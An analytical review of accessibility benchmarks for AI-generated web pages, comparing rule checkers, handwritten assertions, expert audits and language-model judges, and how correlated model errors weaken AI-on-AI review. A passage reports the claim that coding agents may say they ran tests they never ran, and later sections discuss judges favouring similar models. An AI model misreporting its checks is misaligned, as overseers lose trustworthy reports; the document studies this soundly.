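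This is a sensible compromise between counting every instance and counting each type once. Doubling the number of faint passages adds only 0.66 points, so one bad colour in a stylesheet can't dominate the score. A button without a name can stop a screen reader user completely, which is a good reason to give it more weight. But the formula can only weight what axe-core reports. Two models scored zero on the government page, which means only that axe-core found no critical or serious violations there.

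AIMAC's methodology says that automated testing can't catch problems with keyboard navigation, screen reader experience or real-world usability, and that manual testing is still needed. It describes a low score as a cleaner starting point and a perfect score as the minimum that models should achieve.

Contrast errors make up 82.8% of violations in AIMAC, and links without text another 10.8%. In WebAIM's 2025 scan of home pages, the share for contrast was 58%. AIMAC's six most common issues account for 98% of its total and don't include missing text alternatives, which WebAIM found on more than half of home pages. Models therefore seem to make a different mix of mistakes from human developers. They rarely leave out an attribute that a checker tests for, although generated pages may also contain fewer images. Axe-core can't measure whether the text alternatives they write are any good.

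GPT 5.2 Pro has the best score, 2.77, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview the worst, 10.65. Gemini's pages contained 47 links without a name and 29 form controls without a label. When AIMAC changed the scoring settings, the top two and bottom four places stayed the same, but the order changed in places 6 to 16. A full audit could still produce a different ranking, because every version of the score used the same axe-core reports, and axe-core can miss a larger share of one model's errors than another's.

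The same problem affects AIMAC's comparison of AI-generated pages with real sites. Its government pages averaged 9.4 violations, 74.6% fewer than the 37.2 errors WebAIM found on real government sites. But AIMAC used axe-core and WebAIM used WAVE, and the two checkers often report very different numbers for the same page.

AIMAC's latest listed update was in January 2026, so the ranking leaves out the models people use now. Its organisers have announced a new benchmark with Microsoft and an accompanying research paper.

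### Adding tests that operate the page

Microsoft gave eight models 32 prompts for seven kinds of component or page: single checkboxes, checkbox groups, radio button groups, collapsible sections, modal dialogs (windows that block the rest of the page until closed), contact forms and shopping home pages. Each model answered each prompt five times, which produced 1,280 pages. The models worked as agents, so they could run commands and revise their files before submitting.

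Microsoft's program ran axe-core on each page and then ran a script written for that type of component. Each assertion in the script checks a requirement that axe-core doesn't test. For a modal dialog, the script checks whether keyboard focus moves into the dialog when it opens and whether focus gets lost when it closes. For a checkbox, it checks that the space bar works. A page passes only if it breaks none of the selected axe-core rules for WCAG and satisfies every WCAG assertion.

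Without any instructions on accessibility, only 152 of the 1,280 pages passed, or 12%. The table gives the average number of failures per page.

| Model | Pages that passed | Axe-core failures | Assertion failures | Axe-core's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 25% | 0.26 | 1.20 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 0.36 | 1.11 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 0.24 | 1.34 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 3.56 | 0.96 | 79% |
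| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8% | 1.30 | 1.78 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 8.81 | 1.21 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 6% | 1.32 | 2.05 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 3.64 | 2.27 | 62% |

The two sets of tests rank the models very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 comes sixth by axe-core failures and first by assertions. GPT-5.4 comes first by axe-core and fifth by assertions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moves from last to fourth. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

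The last column can mislead because the two kinds of failure are counted in different units. Multiplying the axe-core averages by the 160 pages per model gives about 3,118 failures, but Microsoft's list of failures by rule adds up to only about 597. The averages evidently count every faulty element, while the list counts each rule once per page. Each failed assertion also counts once per page. If a page has the same faint grey text in 30 places, it adds 30 to the axe-core column, but a dialog that fails to take focus adds only one to the assertion column.

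When each failure is counted once per page, axe-core accounts for about 597 of 2,500 failures, or 24%, compared with 62% by the published averages. Microsoft doesn't give this count for each model, but its totals limit how high axe-core's share could be for any one of them. Contrast accounts for 532 of the 597 axe-core failures. Even if Claude Sonnet 4.6 had failed contrast on all 160 of its pages and caused all 65 of the other axe-core failures, axe-core's share for that model would be 54%, not 88%.

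The counting method may also explain part of the change in ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 placed sixth by axe-core, possibly because it used a few colours many times. Such repetition doesn't affect the ranking by assertions, in which the model placed first.

A benchmark that used only axe-core would have passed many pages that failed a handwritten test. Each page that failed an axe-core rule adds at least one to the 597, so at most 597 of the 1,280 pages failed axe-core and at least 683 (53%) passed. Only 152 pages passed both axe-core and the handwritten assertions. That leaves at least 531 pages, or 78% of the 683, that passed axe-core but failed an assertion.

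Many of these failures appear only when someone uses the component. In 130 of the 160 modal dialogs, the content behind the open dialog was not hidden, so a screen reader user could move out of the dialog without realising. In 71 of the dialogs, focus didn't move into the dialog. Other failures concern relationships between parts of the page. In 151 of the 160 checkbox groups, the code didn't connect the help text to the controls it explained, so a screen reader might not announce them together.

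Assertions can also be wrong. All 160 shopping pages failed because they lacked a skip link, which lets keyboard users jump past the menus. Criterion 2.4.1 requires some way to bypass repeated blocks, but W3C's techniques also accept headings or landmarks (labelled regions such as the main content), so some of these pages may have met the criterion. This can't change the overall result much, because the pass rate would be only 24% even if all 160 pages had no other faults.

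Microsoft estimates that the benchmark can reliably detect a difference of about 15.7 percentage points between two models, though the threshold may be higher because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. The 22-point difference between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 exceeds that estimate, but the 11-point difference between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.7 is too small to be reliable.

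The results also don't show whether models are getting better or worse. In *AI-generated accessibility, an update*, the benchmark's maintainer, Fairchild, reports that GPT-5.2 passed 41% of an earlier version, well above the best result on the current one. He warns against comparing the figures directly because the current version has different prompts and stricter assertions. He still concludes that newer models don't produce more accessible pages, but the evidence is thin, since the gap between GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-5.4 is only three points.

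Fairchild suspects that models write inaccessible code because they learned from an inaccessible web. That may explain the poor contrast, but models don't simply reproduce the web's mistakes. Only two of the 1,280 pages failed axe-core's rule on missing text alternatives, though most prompts asked for components that need no images. Models could have learned the simple rules from the plentiful advice online without learning how a dialog should behave.

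### Whole websites and blind testers

A page built around one component leaves out much of what happens on a real site. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 complete websites, with 30 versions each of a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. They combined three agents (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode) with four language models and several levels of reasoning effort. The prompts described the features but didn't ask for accessibility.

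The researchers then used scripts to carry out tasks on each site, such as adding a recipe to the weekly plan, and saved snapshots along the way. They ran axe-core, IBM's Equal Access checker and QualWeb on the snapshots and merged the reports. With the snapshots, the checkers could test more than the page as it first loads, but they still could not test focus order.

All 90 sites failed the contrast criterion, and 58 failed 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value. The average site had 80 faulty elements and failed 3.6 criteria. It is safe to conclude that no site conforms to WCAG unless every contrast failure reported for some site is a false alarm, which is unlikely because contrast is calculated with a formula.

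Meanwhile, 80 of the 90 sites passed every test of whether their features worked. When two students checked nine of the sites by hand, their agreed results matched the automated ones in 126 of 129 cases, so these tests were accurate, but they didn't cover accessibility. About half of the agents' actions were checks of their own work, but no agent ran an accessibility check. The model mentioned accessibility at least once in 39 of the 81 runs with readable summaries of its reasoning.

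Huq and colleagues turned the checkers' reports into a score out of 100:

score = 100 × (1 − (P + B) / 2)

Here P is the share of a site's elements that have a violation, and B is the number of criteria the site violates divided by the number the checkers cover, which the published averages imply is roughly 40. If 10% of a site's elements have violations and the site violates four of 40 criteria, P and B are both 0.1 and the score is 90.

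The researchers chose components such as images, tables, links and form controls partly because checkers can test them. They also left criteria that no checker covers out of the score's denominator. This was better than dividing by all 55 A and AA criteria, which would have given sites credit for requirements that nobody tested, but it means the score describes only the part of WCAG that the checkers cover.

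All the sites fail the standard, yet their average score was 88.33, partly because P depends on the size of the site. Meal planners had 145 faulty elements to course catalogues' 61, but scored only about three points lower.

To assess the sites without relying on checkers, the researchers had three blind testers each try the same tasks on six sites, two of each type. They chose three of the sites from the quarter with the highest scores. The other three were versions that the same agents and models built with extra accessibility instructions. The table covers only the first three.

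| Site | Faulty elements (checkers) | Criteria violated (checkers) | Issues reported by each tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 2 | 10, 7, 5 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2 | 2, 2, 3 |

Huq and colleagues say the testers' reports corroborate the checkers' results. The reports do confirm that even high-scoring sites cause problems for blind people, but they don't support using the checkers' counts to measure how serious those problems are. The travel journal had the most faulty elements but the fewest reported issues, while the meal planner had the most reported issues despite violating only two of the criteria the checkers cover.

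Low contrast, the most common violation in the study, could account for some of this mismatch, because it affects people with low vision but not these testers, who rely on screen readers. The two counts also use different units, since one issue for a tester might involve many elements. Three people and three sites are too few to establish how well the score predicts difficulty. A larger test would need to include people with low vision and people who use only a keyboard.

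The study also adds to doubts about rankings. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score, 92.85, and GPT-5.6 Sol the lowest, 84.77. In AIMAC, however, OpenAI's models took the top places, and in Microsoft's benchmark an earlier Sonnet had by far the most axe-core failures. The versions, tasks and scoring all differ, so the results don't contradict one another, but they give little reason to expect one company's models to do best on a new task. Chance also affects the scores. Across three runs of the same agent and model on the same project, the best and worst scores differed by an average of 6.6 points, not much less than the eight points between the best and worst models.

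### Where experts contradicted the checker

None of these benchmarks included a full manual audit. Guriţă and Vatavu (2025), in *When LLM-Generated Code Perpetuates User Interface Accessibility Barriers*, came closer by running a checker and having two accessibility experts review generated pages. They asked GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku for the home page of a banking app, using one prompt that didn't mention accessibility and another that requested an accessible page with sufficient contrast, text that can be enlarged to 200%, proper headings and labels, and buttons of at least 44 by 44 pixels. They ran each prompt ten times on each model, producing 40 pages.

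The checker and the experts disagreed about whether the second prompt helped:

| | Plain prompt | Accessibility prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, MAUVE++ (checker) | 15.93% | 17.32% |
| Violation rate, experts | 58% | 19% |

Asking for accessibility made the pages slightly worse according to MAUVE++, so a benchmark that used only this checker would have shown no benefit. The experts, however, found two-thirds fewer violations, and the average severity of violations fell from 1.53 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 4. The biggest improvements included keyboard access, where the share of pages with a violation dropped from 80% to zero.

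The two rows aren't directly comparable, because MAUVE++ tests around 50 criteria while the experts assessed ten, and the two rates don't seem to use the same unit. The experts' criteria included everything the second prompt asked for, so their results probably overstate how much that prompt improved the pages as a whole. The change within each row is more informative than the difference between the rows, but it depends on which criteria the row covers.

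It is fairer to compare the experts and MAUVE++ on a single criterion. The experts found that all 20 pages from the plain prompt failed 1.1.1 Non-text Content, which checkers are supposed to handle fairly well. Guriţă and Vatavu report that MAUVE++ found an average of 0.6 failures of this criterion per page, or about 12 in total. Six of those were on a single page, so MAUVE++ can have reported a failure on no more than seven or eight of the 20 pages.

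The experts found higher violation rates for contrast and for enlarging text to 200% with the accessibility prompt, even though the prompt specified both requirements. Each rate was 20%, or only four of 20 pages, so the increases could be chance. Both models are also long out of date, so the study is little evidence of how current models would respond. It is still useful because it shows that a checker's results and experts' results can differ in the direction of a change as well as its size.

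### The newest models on simple components

The most recent results come from Intopia, an accessibility company that updated its benchmark on 3 December 2026. The benchmark tests current models on what Intopia calls the simplest components, using automated tests, browser tests and AI judges, with a light human review. Intopia promotes its own accessibility instructions for models, so it has an interest in showing that models need them. Even without those instructions, Claude Fable 5.2 met 98.8% of the requirements, GPT-6.1 Sol 95.9% and GPT-6 Luna 88.5%.

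These figures are far higher than Microsoft's 12% partly because they use a more generous measure. Intopia reports the share of individual requirements that a model met, whereas Microsoft passes a page only if it meets every requirement tested. If a model meets each requirement 98.8% of the time and its errors are independent, a component with ten requirements would pass completely 89% of the time, and a page with 50 would pass only 55% of the time. Intopia similarly warns that a real page combines dozens of components. The simpler tasks also raise Intopia's scores, and the newer models may well be better.

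The mix of failures is informative because the tests cover more than a checker can. Adding up the results for all eleven models gives the following:

| Type of requirement | Failed | Tested | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to different screens and settings | 67 | 462 | 14.5% |
| Visual design | 275 | 2,442 | 11.3% |
| Keyboard | 157 | 4,224 | 3.7% |
| Semantic markup | 179 | 5,511 | 3.2% |
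| Labels and messages | 0 | 858 | 0% |

Keyboard faults account for 23% of the failures. They have become rare on simple components, but axe-core would miss most of them. No model failed any test of labels and messages, so those tests no longer distinguish between models.

As models improve, the accuracy of the grader matters more. Claude Fable 5.2 failed only 15 of 1,227 tests. If Intopia's graders, which include AI judges, misgraded 1% of the tests, they would make about 12 errors, nearly as many as the 15 failures they recorded.

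## Language models as judges of what checkers miss

The AI judges in Intopia's benchmark are language models that check whether a page meets a requirement. They can assess whether a heading fits the text below it, which a rule-based checker cannot do, and some can also interact with the page. The best system so far found 79% of the failures that experts had confirmed on real pages, with few false alarms, but it covers only ten success criteria. Other judges have done much worse. None of these studies tested whether a judge misses accessibility faults in pages that the same model wrote.

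### Planted faults in generated pages

In *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) looked for semantic faults such as `alt="image"`. They had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o build 300 interfaces from descriptions of real-world websites. They then planted one fault in each of 721 copies of these pages, logged every change, and had the same three models judge the copies. Each judge received the page's HTML and a prompt defining six types of fault.

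The table shows the share of planted faults that each judge found. ARIA labels are hidden names that developers add for screen readers.

| Fault | Example | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alternative | `alt="image"` | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Link | "Click here" | 92% | 94% | 81% |
| Button | "Submit", with no context | 82% | 92% | 82% |
| Heading | Unrelated to its section | 83% | 78% | 51% |
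| ARIA label | Generic or inaccurate | 72% | 94% | 88% |
| Form label | "Field 1" | 83% | 92% | 82% |
| All types | | 83.7% | 91.7% | 79.9% |

The three judges together had a recall of 95% for text alternatives but only 68% for headings. A judge can recognize a poor text alternative such as "image" from the wording alone, but it has to compare a heading with the content below it. Gemini had the highest recall, but its counts varied most when Calò and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same ten pages. GPT was the most consistent and found the fewest problems.

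These figures probably overstate the judges' ability. The prompt listed the six types to look for, and the planted faults were blatant. The judges also saw only code, so they could recognise `alt="image"` as generic but could not compare a specific description with the picture. In W3C's example of its own logo with the text "ERCIM logo", the code looks fine unless the filename reveals the mistake. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, and current models may well do better.

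### The 541 faults on the original pages

Calò and colleagues also ran the judges on the 300 original pages and reported 541 semantic faults, nearly two per page. Just over half were vague buttons and links. The researchers say these faults pass automated checks, but that follows from how they defined the six types. They don't describe running a checker on the pages.

The total is less reliable than the recall figures because it comes from the judges' own reports. Calò and colleagues give no precision for faults that the models made on their own, so we can't tell how many real faults the 541 reports imply. At 85% recall, the pages contained about 320 such faults if half of the reports were right, and about 600 if 95% were right.

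The published numbers also conflict. The bars in the chart of fault types are 296, 286, 217, 157 and 130, which add up to 1,086, about twice the stated total of 541, and headings have no bar. A second chart gives the average number of faults per page as 0.3 for Claude, 1.5 for Gemini and 1.8 for GPT. But 541 faults on 300 pages is an overall average of 1.8, which could match GPT's average only if GPT wrote nearly every page.

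The numbers would be consistent if the second chart showed how many faults each *judge* reported on all 300 pages. The three judges would then have made about 1,080 reports in total, with about 540 from GPT. If this guess is right, one judge reported six times as many faults as another on the same pages, and 541 is the highest of three very different counts.

### What four experts made of the same faults

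Four researchers with training in accessibility then judged 324 buttons, links, images and other components from nine of the pages. Calò and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts' average kappa was about 0.24, and pairs ranged from almost zero to 0.46. This is low. If two people each marked 80% of the components as adequate, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 76%.

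The model judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But when compared against the log of planted faults, the judges scored between 0.69 and 0.94, while the experts scored 0.23. Calò and colleagues suggest this could be because the planted faults follow artificial patterns that models recognise easily, or because people take more account of context.

The experts' disagreements at least partly support the second explanation. They differed, for example, on whether "Submit" is clear enough on a page with a single form. WCAG criterion 2.4.4 allows the text around a link to explain where it leads, so a judge that flags every "Read more" will report some links that meet the standard. Links and buttons account for over half of the judges' reports on the original pages, so these errors could considerably lower the judges' precision.

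### Asking about one criterion at a time

Calò and colleagues asked their judges about six faults at once, whereas GenA11y, which He, Huq and Malek present in *Enhancing Web Accessibility*, checks one success criterion at a time. For each criterion, the program extracts the relevant parts of the page, such as the images or links, along with their styles and screenshots, and gives them to the model with questions specific to that criterion. The model doesn't have to search a whole page for every kind of fault, and its answer is already tied to a criterion.

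GenA11y had a precision of 94.5% and a recall of 87.61% in tests by He, Huq and Malek. Zhong and colleagues later ran it with four newer models on their 682 test cases. Its average recall was 31.0%, and about 39% of its reports were false.

Both results can be correct, because a judge's score, like a rule-based checker's, depends on the mix of faults in the test set. Four of the ten criteria in Zhong and colleagues' set concern keyboard access or focus, and GenA11y includes no questions about them.

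GenA11y's recall on real pages also depended on the model, with a gap of 23 percentage points between the best and worst of the four. A model that did best in one checker could do worst in another, so a developer can't choose a model from a general ranking alone.

When Zhong and colleagues traced the errors of GenA11y and two similar checkers, they found that the models' own mistakes caused only a small portion of them. Most missed failures occurred because the prompt didn't cover them or because the checker hadn't collected enough evidence. For example, a model can't determine from a screenshot whether the Escape key closes a dialog.

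### A judge that operates the page

Zhong and colleagues built InterA11y to supply what was missing. They wrote 24 new rubric items (instructions on what evidence to collect and how to decide) and kept 11 from GenA11y. They also wrote 46 small programs (tools) that inspect the page, press keys, monitor how the page responds and record what a simulated screen reader announces.

InterA11y starts by collecting evidence and listing the elements that each criterion might concern. Ordinary code settles the clear cases. For example, it fails an image that has no text alternative. For the rest, a language model reads the evidence and can call further tools before giving a verdict. To decide whether a chart conveys information by colour alone, it can request a greyscale version and check whether the categories can still be told apart.

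The 682 test cases show what each part contributes:

| Version | Recall | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| GenA11y | 31.0% | 39.2% |
| With the new rubrics | 64.2% | 31.1% |
| With the new rubrics and fixed checks | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Full InterA11y, with tools the model can call | 76.4% | 9.4% |

Most of the gain in recall came from telling the model what to look for. Letting it call tools mainly prevented false alarms, and the further rise in recall with tools could be due to chance. Tool use also made the choice of model matter less. These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Zhong and colleagues developed the rubrics and tools on the same cases they used for scoring.

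The better test used the 197 elements from real pages on which Zhong and colleagues had also run the rule-based checkers. InterA11y found 79.0% of the 107 failures, and 93.1% of its reports were correct. Its recall ranged from 76.6% to 84.1% across the four models. The best earlier checker based on a language model found 44.4%.

Detection rates varied widely by type of failure. InterA11y found nearly all the bad text alternatives and unclear links, but only 52.7% of the keyboard and focus failures and half of those involving cues and feedback, such as error messages. The best combination of rules came within ten percentage points of InterA11y on keyboard and focus failures, but a quarter of its reports were false, compared with 8.8% of InterA11y's. Operating the page therefore helps, but still misses many interactive failures.

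Giving a model a browser is not enough for it to find most accessibility failures. Zhong and colleagues gave the same rubrics to two general-purpose web agents, which could already click, type and scroll. The better one found 36.0% of the failures, and about a quarter of its reports were false. Both agents improved when given InterA11y's tools, but each still found less than 45% of the failures.

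InterA11y's precision would probably be lower in everyday use than in the test, where more than half of the elements had failures. It wrongly reported about 7% of the 90 elements without failures, a figure calculated from its recall and precision. If it examined 1,000 elements of which only 50 had failures, at the same rates it would report about 40 of the 50 and about 66 correct elements, for a precision of 37%. Its actual precision depends on how common failures are among the elements it selects, which nobody has measured on complete pages.

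The program is also slow. Judging one element against one criterion takes 109 seconds on average across all models, and costs about a cent with the cheapest model. A page with 200 such cases would cost about two dollars and take six hours if the program handled them one at a time, while axe-core takes seconds.

### Finding the place but not the rule

Results from a Dutch university were much worse. *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing* (van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that sends parts of a page to a locally hosted version of Microsoft's Copilot. Like GenA11y, it uses a separate prompt for each criterion, with common failure patterns and conditions for a pass. The researchers tested it on two of the university's pages that experts had already audited.

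| | First page | Second page |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code located | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Correct criterion assigned | 20.3% | 17.9% |
| Precision | 4.5% | 2.4% |

The model often pointed to code that was faulty but named the wrong requirement. On the second page, only about one report in 40 was right. The model gave 92 fully correct explanations, but most concerned the same fault, which a rule could check for: a "favourite" button without the attribute that indicates whether it is on. Only one suggested repair for each page was fully correct.

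Two pages are a very small sample, and the pages may have changed between the audit and the test. Some of the reports counted as false may be real failures that the auditors didn't list. Processing was so slow that van de Hoef and colleagues couldn't refine their prompts. Their abstract calls the model fine-tuned, but they acknowledge that they only prompted it. The study is weak evidence about what the best judges can do, but it is a good warning that a carefully structured prompt doesn't guarantee a usable audit, and that finding suspicious code is a different ability from applying WCAG.

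Identifying the right criterion as well as the right location matters most when the result is a grade, because a benchmark that counts failures by criterion can't use a report that names the wrong one. A developer looking for places to inspect can still use that report if the location is right.

The same paper cites earlier studies with far better results, including one in which GPT-4o found 88% of planted violations and Lighthouse found 24%. Differences in method probably explain much of the spread. Aljedaani and Mollik (2026), in *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, reviewed 33 studies and found that researchers evaluate these systems in widely varying ways, often without involving disabled people. Most studies deal with text and with faults explicit in the page's structure, which are easier cases for a language model.

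### Rules or judges

The strongest practical argument for rules is that they are repeatable. Axe-core gives the same result every time it tests the same page, and a developer can look up the rule behind each report. It also raises few false alarms. If a language model judge wrongly flags 7% of correct elements, and its errors are independent, a page with 50 correct elements has about a 3% chance of a clean report. A team that blocks every page with a reported failure could not use such a judge.

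Barrell (2026), who writes for Deque, argues in *Debunking AI agent accessibility claims and solving AI alignment for accessibility* that nobody should rely on AI agents to verify their own accessibility work, because an agent may claim to have run tests that it never ran. Barrell recommends having a conventional program decide what the model does and sees, limit it to answering yes-or-no questions, and keep its own record of what happened. The program then determines whether the page passes.

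Deque sells rule-based testing tools, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The argument is sound for agents that report on their own work, but it gives little reason to reject a separate judge. The program also still uses a language model to make its judgements. Its design has much in common with InterA11y, in which fixed tools gather the evidence and the model interprets it.

The argument for using language models as judges is that adding more rules to a checker will never establish whether a sentence describes a photograph. *AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) divides violations into syntactic ones, such as a missing attribute, layout ones, such as poor contrast, and semantic ones. It finds that existing tools handle syntactic and layout violations efficiently and accurately but fail to identify semantic ones.

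A language model's strengths are roughly the reverse. Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, tested a model called Kimi K2.5 and scored it with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Kimi scored 0.83 on semantic violations, 0.62 on syntactic ones and 0.48 on layout. The low layout score is unsurprising, because the researchers removed the style blocks from each page before showing it to the model, which left it without the colours it needed to calculate contrast.

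Oyelayo and colleagues also conclude that Kimi and axe-core perform about equally well overall, each with an F1 of about 0.65. That comparison means little because the tools were scored only on detecting whether a page contained any violation, and exactly half of the 662 pages did. A program that reported a violation on every page would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67.

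The evidence therefore favours dividing the work between code and a language model. Code should calculate contrast, check for missing attributes and simulate key presses, and the model should judge meaning from what the code collects. The drawback is that part of the grade then depends on a model, whose errors are less predictable than those of a rule.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

A judge is least useful when it misses the same faults that the code's author missed. This is a particular concern when both are language models, because companies train them on similar data and with similar methods.

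*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

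Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that accurate models miss only hard or misleading questions, and a misleading question has one especially tempting wrong answer. Whatever the reason, replacing a weak judge with a strong one may reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

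Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. The judge gave other models credit for any mistake it shared with them. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. Models stronger than the judge scored too low, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this more directly. Their judges decided whether free-text answers were correct without seeing the right answer. Their measure of similarity between two models adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, so only agreement beyond 82% indicates similar errors.

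Goel and colleagues tested nine language models as judges and found that all of them gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Using a judge that didn't write the answer is therefore not enough to remove the bias. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

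Both studies used models that are now old and questions with a single correct answer, and neither tested web pages. Their results make it likely that an AI judge shares blind spots with an AI author, but don't show how many accessibility faults the judge would miss as a result.

### Reviewing one's own code

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examines models that convert old programs to a newer version of a language and then check their own work. The models caught about 68% of the cases in which the conversion had silently changed what the program does. One model missed every such change of its own, while the model that made the most caught all of its own.

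In some cases, the model approved faulty code even though its answer described the relevant rule. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3. One model's answer described this difference correctly but concluded that the converted program would behave as before.

Having a different model review the code helps in some pairings and does harm in others. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review and, if necessary, rewrite each other's solutions or their own. The reviewers couldn't run the code. The table shows the share of programs that passed the tests.

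| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 caught enough of its own mistakes to improve its programs considerably. But it made Claude's programs worse, breaking 13 that worked and fixing only three. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than its independence. The harm to Claude's programs is consistent with *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which reports that models tend to find fault with correct code when they check it against requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

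In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured only error detection, planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from independence, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Song also found that two Claude sessions both caught only 52% of the errors that at least one of them caught. A judge therefore misses many errors by chance rather than because of a fixed blind spot, and a second reading by the same model can catch some of them. The overlap was only a little lower for pairs of different models, at 37% to 46%.

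### Adding more judges

Researchers often try to make automatic grades more reliable by having several models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven companies on a task that requires deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli converted the correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

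n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. At that correlation, n can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges are added.

The panel of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Unanimity among AI judges is also weaker evidence than it appears. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong.

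Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a version of the covariance formula that also applies to pairs of fault-finding methods. If two judges accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

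p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Choosing moderately more accurate judges can reduce the faults that both miss by more than choosing judges whose errors are less correlated. Suppose two judges each wrongly pass 20% of faults, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both then pass 9.8% of faults. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 but using judges that each pass only 15% of faults lowers it to 6.8%.

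The two correlations in this example are the averages Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller than in the example. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a second type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

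Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers, which is to ask the judges about both a claim and its opposite. If two judges both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they have made a mistake together. A tester could similarly ask whether a text alternative describes an image and, in a separate session, whether it fails to describe it. However, the method can't catch judges that are consistently wrong, and such cases made up between 22% and 70% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the data.

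Voting also can't help with a fault that every judge misses. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models and finds that all of them fail on some open-ended mathematics and code tasks. The share of such tasks was higher than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest, whereas in multiple-choice tests it was close to zero. A pass-or-fail verdict is like a multiple-choice question with two options, so at least one judge in a large panel will usually be right, but the tester still has to know which one to believe.

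### The missing test on web pages

For accessibility, Calò and colleagues' results give a first indication of how detection varies with the model that wrote the page. The three judges together found 90.3% of the faults planted in GPT's pages, 86.9% of those in Claude's and 77.7% of those in Gemini's. All three judges did worst on Gemini's pages, apparently because something about those pages, such as their length or structure, made the faults harder to detect.

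These figures can't show whether a judge is lenient towards its own model, because they combine the results of all three judges. A breakdown by judge and author wouldn't settle the question either, because the researchers planted the faults, and none was a mistake that the authoring model had made and failed to notice. A model might reliably detect a planted `alt="image"` and still approve the slightly inaccurate descriptions it tends to write.

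A suitable test would have each judge grade pages by every model, using faults that the models made on their own and that experts had confirmed. If Gemini's recall fell more than the other judges' recall did when they moved from other models' pages to Gemini's, the likely explanation would be that Gemini overlooks the same kinds of faults as a judge that it does as an author. A fall in Gemini's recall alone would not show this, since its pages might be harder to judge.

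## What happens when models are steered or trained by a checker

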